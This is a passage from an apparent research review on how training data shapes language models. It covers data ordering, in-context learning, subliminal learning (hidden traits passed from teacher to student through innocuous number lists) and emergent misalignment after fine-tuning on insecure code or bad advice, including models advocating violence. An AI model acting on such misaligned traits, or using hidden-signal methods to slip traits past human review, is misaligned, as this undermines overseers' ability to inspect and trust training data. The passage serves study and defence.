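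During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed to connect a name with a fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a later checkpoint of another run. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Biographies seen early therefore help the model develop these patterns, after which it can learn facts from the biographies it sees. This may also explain why the stage of training made so little difference in OLMo, which had probably developed such patterns well before the end of its first 170 billion tokens.

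Later training also determines whether an early example still matters. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies only partly prevented this.

Changing the documents themselves gives less consistent results. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents about a fact generally helped the model learn it and removing them hindered learning, though adding documents did not guarantee learning and removing them did not always prevent it.

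### The case for studying training dynamics

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers rely too heavily on correcting finished models and should study how training produces the models' behaviour. They say an explanation of one model's answer applies only to that model, whereas an explanation of how training produces a behaviour could apply to every model trained similarly.

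Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a property before training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a desired property. Developers already routinely predict the loss of large models, but not their biases or safety. Biderman and colleagues consider prediction alone insufficient, because a curve can fit past runs without explaining them.

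Memorisation is the best example of a timing effect. Researchers predicted that the Pythia models would be more likely to memorise text they saw later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Nobody can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. Recency isn't the whole explanation, since one study found that models memorised text most readily 10–20% of the way through training.

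Some critics reply that engineering works well enough without such theories, or that safety problems are too urgent to wait for them. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but point out that they can be brittle. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. This brittleness is a good reason to want to understand training better, although it doesn't show that we can. The paper is a position statement with no new experiments.

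### Does timing lead to better curricula?

A more practical objection is that knowing when data matter may not help anyone choose a better training order. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in orders based on word frequency, the variety of verbs and the age at which people learn the words. In a statistical model of the training runs, every order produced the same sequence of learning phases. The curricula mainly changed how long the Pythia models spent in each phase. They also made training more stable in the smallest models, but the differences were smaller at 410 million parameters.

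The order of the training data still had some effect. In a small model, reversing the verb-based curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) also found that training on ordered data worked better than training on the same data shuffled. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau in their experiment by training on a subset of the people first, and the final model had learned more facts. They call this a rare example of a curriculum that helps a language model.

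The best evidence that timing can be useful comes from Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. After training a model, they measured its loss on every training batch, in training order. The loss was lowest on batches from a particular part of training, which suggests that the model retained them best. To test whether good data should go there, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and put five billion tokens of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. For all three step-size schedules they tried, the best place for the code was the tenth whose batches had the lowest loss after training.

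This was not always the end of training. With AdamW, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates. Let $\alpha_t$ be the step size multiplied by the strength of weight decay, a rule that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The weight of the update at step $t$ is then

$$c_t=\alpha_t\prod_{s>t}(1-\alpha_s)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.001 for 7,000 steps and then drops to 0.00001 for the last 3,000. An update just before the drop keeps a weight of about 0.00097, nearly 100 times that of the last update. Bergsma and colleagues combined these weights with a correction for the fading effect of early updates, and could predict the shape of the whole curve before training. They use this to explain why Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained nothing from mathematics problems at the end of training. Those problems filled only about three updates, when the step size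 was almost zero.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found a similar dependence on the step size. Increasing the share of carefully chosen data in the last tenth of training gave the best result when the step size stayed constant until that point and then fell. The same change made the score slightly worse when the step size declined smoothly throughout training.

Putting unusual data first does not reliably help, because the effect also depends on what the data contains. According to *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data improved later question answering most when it came before ordinary text, helped less when it came during pretraining, and gave no average improvement when it came afterwards. But *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that starting with material such as code, mathematics or other languages made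 models with up to a billion parameters worse at learning English later.

Timing can improve a curriculum, but much of the benefit seems to depend on the step size and on what the model trains on next. None of these experiments used stagewise influence to choose the order of the data. The AdamW weights predict where in training a model will retain data best, but they don't measure the influence of individual examples.

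## Which statistics of the data a model learns

Some properties belong to a dataset as a whole, such as the order of its items, how often items repeat, how many rare items there are and which words tend to occur together. To attribute a behaviour to one of these properties, researchers train separate models on versions of a dataset that differ in that property and in as little else as possible, then compare the results. This resembles changing the proportions of data sources, except that the property can vary within a single source.

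This kind of attribution can't identify the responsible documents. As with duplicates, deleting one training sequence out of a million changes almost nothing, even if a property that many sequences share has a large effect.

### Repetition and rare classes

A model can answer a question from knowledge stored in its parameters or, through in-context learning, from examples in the prompt. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) investigated which properties of the data favour each strategy. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth drawing for a transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

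In *bursty* sequences, the character in the ninth drawing also appeared three times among the first eight. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't find the right label by picking the most common one. It could either remember the label or copy it from the context. The other sequences contained random characters, so the model usually had to remember the label.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. The test of in-context learning used two new characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1, with four examples of each in the context. The test of memory used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the context contained no example of the final character. Guessing would be right half the time in the first test and about once in 1,600 attempts in the second.

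Making more of the training sequences bursty improved in-context learning and weakened memory. With 90% of sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters, probably because the model has few chances to memorise the labels of rare characters, while repetition lets it find those labels in the context. Giving each character several possible labels, or more varied drawings, also favoured in-context learning.

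In these experiments, no model was good at both tests. The two abilities coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others, following Zipf's law:

$$p(x)\propto\frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

Here $x$ is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common. When $\alpha=1$, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first. At this setting, the model memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly the same exponent.

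The data alone weren't sufficient. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, were trained on the same kind of sequences but never did better than chance on the in-context test.

### What kind of repetition matters

Later work broadly supports these findings. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), in-context learning emerges only after much more training, or not at all, when the data lack rare tokens, burstiness and variation within classes. But *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) found that burstiness alone did not produce in-context learning on three datasets of more complex images, including CIFAR-100. In-context learning appeared on all three when the context contained exact copies of the final image instead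 of different images of the same class.

Bratulić and colleagues argue that the model has to learn both to attach each label to the image before it and to recognise which earlier image matches the final one, and that neither skill helps without the other. An exact copy of the final image makes matching trivial, so the model can learn to attach the labels first. On Omniglot, one exact copy was enough, which is why they conclude that burstiness isn't essential. But one copy is still a repetition, so the result mainly changes which kind of repetition seems to matter.

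Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how repetition in ordinary English text affects induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. They kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair. In artificial text, the main factors were how often pairs repeated and how reliably the first token predicted the second. The overall distribution of token frequencies mattered only in borderline cases.

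In English text, the amount of repetition had no significant effect on when the heads formed. But *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that in an artificial task, repetition within a context made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across training examples made it appear up to twice as soon.

In-context learning can also disappear after it emerges. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that it eventually gives way to a strategy that uses both the context and memorised labels. Exact copies reduced this decline in experiments by Bratulić and colleagues.

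### Properties that change together

Controlled changes are necessary because many of these properties vary together. Chan and colleagues rotated and flipped the original characters to get 12,800, which strengthened in-context learning further. But some characters look the same when rotated or flipped, so this also gave identical drawings several labels, which by itself favours in-context learning.

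Context length is another example. A longer stretch of natural text contains more repeated pairs, which is why Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition separately. They also found that the number of updates before induction heads form is approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the context length in tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%. But each update then processes twice as many tokens, so the model needs 30% more tokens in total. Longer contexts therefore speed up learning by one measure and slow it down by the other. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which found that longer contexts slow the formation of these heads, suggests that burstiness may work partly by bringing matching items closer together.

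A well-chosen change to the training data can isolate one attribute. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) limited how many colours could appear in each training image. On images outside the training distribution, accuracy at identifying shapes rose by up to 14.8%, while accuracy at identifying colours fell by up to 14.3%. Accuracy for material and size barely changed.

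### Simple statistics first

Models also learn some statistics earlier than others. The *order* of a statistic is the number of input values multiplied together before averaging. The average brightness of one pixel has order one, and the average product of two pixels' brightness has order two. In text, the frequency of single tokens has order one and the frequency of adjacent pairs has order two.

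Suppose an image has three pixels, each equal to 1 or −1. Their product is always 1 in class A and always −1 in class B, and the four possible images in each class are equally common. In both classes, every pixel averages zero, and so does the product of every pair. Only the third-order statistic, the average product of all three pixels, differs between the classes, so a classifier that used only first- and second-order statistics would do no better than chance.

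Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, tested which orders of statistics an image classifier uses. They made a copy of CIFAR-10 by fitting a Gaussian to each class and sampling new images from it. These images matched each class's mean and covariance but had no higher-order structure, so they looked like coloured noise. They made two other copies with image generators of different quality. They then trained one network on the real photographs and one on each copy, all from the same initial weights, and tested every network on real photographs.

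| Training images | Structure preserved in each class | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples | Means and covariances only | About 50 |
| Images from the weaker generator | Some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
| Images from the better generator | More higher-order structure | About 2,000 |

Higher-order structure made no difference to accuracy for the first 50 steps. The generated images weren't matched to any exact order, so the later figures don't show when the network learned third-order statistics specifically.

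Refinetti and colleagues explain the sequence using a single artificial neuron. They expand its gradient in powers of its weights. The first term depends only on the difference between the class means, the next adds the covariances, and fourth-order statistics appear only in a later term.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on synthetic ones. In one test, they edited images so that their means and covariances matched those of another class, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% expected by chance. By the end of training, this figure had often fallen below 10%, because the networks had come to rely on higher-order structure. Early in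 training, a photograph therefore probably matters mainly through its small contribution to the averages for its class, and many other photographs could make the same contribution.

Language models went through a similar sequence. Belrose and colleagues generated text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens or adjacent pairs in the training data, and measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on it. The loss fell for the first 64 to 256 steps, then rose until about step 1,000. It later fell again, probably because the models had learned to infer the frequencies from the context. The seed made very little difference.

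*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same bias in models that generate images. But the order of a statistic may not be the cause. Biderman and colleagues point out that networks might learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these may happen to be simple. Separating the two explanations would require training data in which complex patterns are more common than simple ones.

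### Subliminal learning

Some statistics affect a model even though no human reader would notice them. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Instruct a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls.
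2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the *student*, on these lists without the instruction.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained on the output of a teacher that loves owls becomes more likely to choose owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 number lists from a teacher that loved cats. When asked what animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

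The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and a short calculation shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $L$ the loss on the trait, which is low when the model has the trait. Suppose the teacher has taken one small step $\Delta=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $s$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $sJ^\top J\Delta$. The loss on the trait changes by approximately

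$$\nabla L^\top\big(sJ^\top J\Delta\big)=-\frac{s}{\eta}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$$

A square can't be negative, so the step either lowers the loss on the trait or leaves it unchanged, whatever the unrelated inputs are. If the student starts from different parameters, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, so the result is no longer a square and can have either sign.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both zero at the start, and $a$ measures the trait. The teacher has moved to $a=1$, while the student is still at the start. On an unrelated input the output is $a+2b$, so the teacher gives 1 and the student gives 0. A gradient step of size 0.1 towards the teacher's output raises the student's $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.2, so the student gains some of the trait. If the student were a different model whose output is $-a+2b$, a step of the same size towards the same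 teacher output of 1 would lower $a$ by 0.1.

### From one step to a whole training run

This calculation covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student towards the teacher. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a stronger signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

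In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the argument holds over many steps. Their teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, despite never training on digits. The student's updates reduced the loss on digits in 78% of steps, but only slightly each time. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

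*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to this design. It shows that having only a few extra outputs limits how much of the teacher's change can reach the student, and argues that noise works better than real images because it activates more of the features that the two tasks share.

In language models, Blank and colleagues trace the transfer to a *steering vector*, which shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one main direction, and fine-tuning shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it generated the student's training numbers eliminated almost all of the effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this pattern in students only when they had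 created the teacher's trait with a steering vector, not when they had instructed the teacher. The two teams mostly used different models, and a single direction may not explain every case.

The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose *rank* limits how complex the change can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One set of students named a wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 20% with another. The digit experiment didn't use LoRA, however, so not all subliminal learning is a product of LoRA.

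### Why reading the examples doesn't help

The hidden signal in the numbers seems to depend largely on accidental connections in the weights, which the teacher and student share but a human reader has no access to. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal came from meaningful associations, such as nine with a cat's nine lives, by adding the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. Noise should weaken such associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another.

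The signal may also be too weak to see in any one example. If a trait raises the frequency of one number from 1% to 1.1%, seeing that number once favours the trait by odds of only 1.1 to 1. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, the combined odds typically reach about 130 to 1.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, compared ways of recovering the trait from 10,000 lists. When they gave a language model examples from the data and asked it to propose and improve prompts that might have produced them, it named the animal in none of 20 attempts. Their own method, which searches for the instruction that makes the whole dataset most probable under the original model, named the animal in 18 of 20. It sometimes recovered the trait even when fine-tuning on the data hadn't passed the trait to a student.

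### Do some examples carry more of the trait?

Amjith and colleagues report that, in earlier work, Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on rare *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Ignoring these tokens during training removes most of the transfer. But finding them requires comparing teachers, so someone who has only the dataset can't identify them by reading it.

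A rival theory attributes the transfer to *entangled* tokens, such as a number that becomes more likely whenever "owl" does. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found little support for this theory in number data. The ten numbers most strongly linked to a trait barely predicted how much the trait transferred. Changes across the whole distribution of numbers predicted it better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.72.

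Scores for individual examples can still be useful. Hu and colleagues scored existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how well they agreed with an instruction describing a trait. Training on pairs selected by these scores made models sycophantic or misaligned, even when a different model had done the scoring. However, the method can rank examples only for a trait that someone has already specified.

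In 678 of 900 comparisons by Zhao and Zhong, training a student strengthened some other trait more than the teacher's own, so the student's largest gain may not identify the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Students can also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude towards it. In experiments by Amjith and colleagues, students of teachers that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of teachers that loved cats. The teacher's attitude made more difference when the topic was the colour crimson.

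Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to find a trait that nobody has specified. They have one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tune the same original model on each, and compare the changes in the parameters. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

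$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

The method favours changes of about the same size in every dataset over those that vary with the task. Amplifying the estimated direction made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects, and removing it suppressed the preference with little effect on the tasks. The method fails if the trait transfers unevenly between datasets or if the tasks require it. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so someone has to check how that direction changes the model's behaviour.

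## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning, studied with these methods

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or career advice can have the same effect.

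Unlike in subliminal learning, a reader can see what is wrong with each training example. But no example contains the behaviour that appears later, so searching the data for text that resembles the model's harmful answers helps little.

Researchers usually measure the effect with a misalignment rate. The fine-tuned model answers a few open-ended questions, another language model grades the answers, and the rate is the share graded below some threshold. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate on the eight standard questions with changes in eight separate behaviours, using 104 combinations of models and datasets, each trained only once. The rate correlated well with the average change (0.84). But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. Models trained on insecure code had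 an average rate of zero on the eight questions, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. An attribution score for the misalignment rate therefore combines several behaviours, and the training examples that cause one may not cause another.

### Which bad advice matters most

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model then answered 44 questions ten times each, and another model graded every answer from 0 to 9. Answers graded below 3 counted as misaligned. Over 95% of the original model's answers were aligned, but after fine-tuning about 45% were misaligned.

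To compute influence scores, they needed a measurement that covered many possible answers. Let $s_{qk}$ be the grade of answer $y_{qk}$ to question $q$, and $\bar s_q$ the average grade for that question. Up to sign and scale, the gradient of their measurement is

$$\sum_{q,k}\big(s_{qk}-\bar s_q\big)\,\nabla\log p(y_{qk}\mid q)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the answer. Aligned and misaligned answers have opposite signs, so whatever they share, such as fluent English, mostly cancels out. Paulo and colleagues put this gradient into the influence function, using the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian. They also tried a faster score, the cosine similarity between this gradient and the gradient of each training example, which worked almost as well.

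They tested the scores by removing a fifth of the data and fine-tuning again. Because results vary across seeds, they ran each filter 12 times, with four sets of starting weights and three data orders.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | No significant change |
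| 20% that the classifier rated least harmful | About 47% |

Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant made almost no difference, so the results don't come from shorter training. Influence scores also separated the data better than the safety classifier, WildGuard, did on bad advice about cars and education.

The most influential examples are often absurd. They include advice to a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to become a lead scientist at NASA, and advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples include milder failures, such as suggesting a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But influence correlated only moderately with ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was, and choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less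 than choosing it by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

### What the results mean for pointwise scores

These experiments are good evidence that pointwise scores can rank groups usefully. Training on the most influential 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential 5%. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal bins by influence and trained a separate set of models on each. The top bin raised the rate by about 20 percentage points compared with a random tenth of the data, and the bottom bin lowered it by about 20. The bins in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores are informative across the whole range.

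Examples with low scores can still cause misalignment. Training on only the least influential 5% raised the misalignment rate from under 5% in the original model to about 20%. Yet removing the least influential 20% from the full dataset made the model *more* misaligned. Low-scoring examples therefore seem to cause misalignment when they are the only training data and to reduce it when they replace worse examples, and no fixed score per example can describe both effects.

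The data are also highly redundant. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples (295) caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all 5,900. Removing a random 1,180 examples barely changed the rate, so no single example can explain the behaviour.

The model stayed mostly aligned when fine-tuned on only 1% of the data (59 examples), even when these were the most influential examples. But 59 examples are enough for only about four updates. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the number of updates in a full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the usual misalignment and the least influential 1% produced very little.

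The scores partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. Training on the least influential 20% reduced misaligned answers within the training domain from about 95% to slightly below 80%. An example can therefore score low because the model learns less bad advice from it, even if what the model does learn generalises just as widely.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

A developer choosing a dataset would rather know before training whether it will make the model misaligned. One approach uses *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector $v$ is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. For a training question $x$ with answer $y$, the original model also writes its own answer $y'$. The example's *projection difference* is

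$$v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where $a$ is the list of activations at one layer. Averaging this over all the examples gives a prediction for the dataset.

Suppose a training answer has a projection of 3 on the evil direction and the model's own answer has a projection of 0.5. The difference is 2.5, so training on this example should make the model more evil. If the model's own answer also had a projection of 3, the difference would be zero, and training should not make the model more evil. A faster variant, the *vector filter*, uses only the training answer, so it would give a score of 3 in both cases.

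In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict whether fine-tuning will produce a particular failure, such as deception, by having a language model read the data. The model rates how coherently the dataset encourages that failure and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it. They tested the method on datasets and models that weren't used to fit the regression. Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, the method ranked them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model asked for a direct forecast.

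These forecasts predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in conversation. When Chen, Lee and colleagues used the forecasts to filter ordinary chat data, filtering generally reduced misaligned choices on the multiple-choice tests. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, however, its advantage over no filtering was within the margin of error, and dropping a random half of the data did worse than no filtering. Forecasting that a dataset is risky also doesn't by itself identify which examples to remove.

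### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

Influence functions can use trait directions too. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ask which training examples strengthen a trait. They keep the usual formula but replace the loss on a test answer with the activation along the trait's direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_z$$

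Concept Influence is meant to stop the scores from depending on the wording of one answer. For example, a model's violent answer about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced it to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence traced it to groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, most of which came from the harmful half of the data.

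Kowal and colleagues also show how projection relates to this formula. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and $\nabla_a\ell_z$ the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix gives

$$v^\top J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top\,\nabla_a\ell_z$$

If we also replace $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$ with the identity, we get $v^\top\nabla_a\ell_z$, which measures how far the example pushes its own activations along the trait direction. They argue that the projection difference is roughly proportional to this quantity.

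The second replacement is drastic for emergent misalignment because it removes the product $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$, which describes how an update on a training example changes the activations on a test question. This product therefore contains the link between a faulty program in the training data and a test question about revenge. Without it, projection can only detect training text that already resembles the trait.

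The experiments broadly fit this explanation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was benign. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another model grade how evil the retrained models' answers were.

| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples | Results for the evil trait |
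|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | Good on opinions and medical advice, sometimes failed completely on mathematics |
| Projection difference | 142 | Good on opinions and medical advice, less reliable on mathematics |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | More reliable than projection when the training subject was far from the test questions |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Best on all four datasets |

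The times for the last two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the examples that the influence methods selected gave a score about ten times higher. Concept Influence was not always the best method, since projection difference did better for sycophancy on opinions and medical advice.

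A half-benign dataset is an easier test than an entirely harmful one, because a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and changed the misalignment rate about as much as influence scores did. It trailed influence scores much more clearly when all the advice was bad.

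The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised the evil score from 0.5 to about 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. About 2–3% of the collection is openly toxic, the kind of text that projection should detect easily.

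### Linking insecure code to harmful answers through gradients

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients reveal a connection between insecure code and the unrelated harmful answers a model gives after fine-tuning on it. They scored 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones by how closely each program's gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. The table shows the probability that a random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

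| Model used for the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, using the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The connection is clear in the fine-tuned Mistral model but weak in Qwen. It was nearly absent in both before fine-tuning, so a developer could not have used these scores to predict the misalignment. Reddy and colleagues also didn't remove the high-scoring programs and retrain, so the result shows a similarity between gradients but not which programs caused the misalignment.

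They did test removal on a different problem, the gradual loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning. They removed 20% of Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples, choosing the examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. Scoring the whole collection took about an hour on eight processors. An automated attack succeeded on 30% of harmful requests against Llama 3.2 1B trained on the remaining data, compared with 38% when it was trained on all the data. Two other small models also became harder to attack, and most other abilities changed little. Filtering with a language model that judged each example's content barely helped.

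With Llama, the attack's success rate fell steadily as the share of examples removed rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39%. Past some point, the filter was probably removing examples that supported safety, and the ranking alone doesn't show where to stop.

### Do models agree about the harmful examples?

Paulo and colleagues repeated their main test on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families. In each, removing the most influential 20% of examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%. But the most influential examples often differed between models. Influence scores from different seeds of one model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores were not clearly more similar within a model family than across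 families. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own.

This seems to conflict with the Tulu experiment, where scores from a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters improved safety in Llama and Olmo models too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harm depends more on the model than a general tendency to weaken safety does. Their results on insecure code support this, since the Qwen model ranked secure programs above insecure ones when given Mistral's harmful answers. For emergent misalignment, computing the scores on the model that will be trained is therefore safer.

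Models also differ in how easily they become misaligned. Under one fine-tuning recipe, Domingues and colleagues found an average worsening of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's result may be due to its unusual architecture, because the small add-on they trained left much of the model untouched. Part of Ministral's worsening may be due to a loss of general ability.

### How misalignment develops during fine-tuning

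In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how broad misalignment relates to learning the narrow task. In most of the model and dataset combinations they tested, misalignment rose as training loss fell. They then looked for a way to teach the task without causing broad misalignment, by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules. If different schedules led to different minima, one run might match another's training loss but remain better aligned.

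No run had both a lower training loss and clearly better alignment than another run. With 200 or more test questions, the largest alignment advantage of any run over one with a higher training loss was about 2 to 4 points out of 100. With only 24 questions it was 16 to 17 points, so a small test could easily suggest a solution that isn't there. The training schedules covered only one model and one dataset, so these results don't rule out a better-aligned solution elsewhere.

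The link with training loss is hard to reconcile with one result from Paulo and colleagues. If learning more of the narrow task always increased misalignment, training on all 5,900 examples should have caused more misalignment than training on a random 5%, but it caused slightly less. The two teams used different models and data. Longer training on varied examples might also help a model limit its bad advice to the subject it was trained on, but nobody has tested this explanation.

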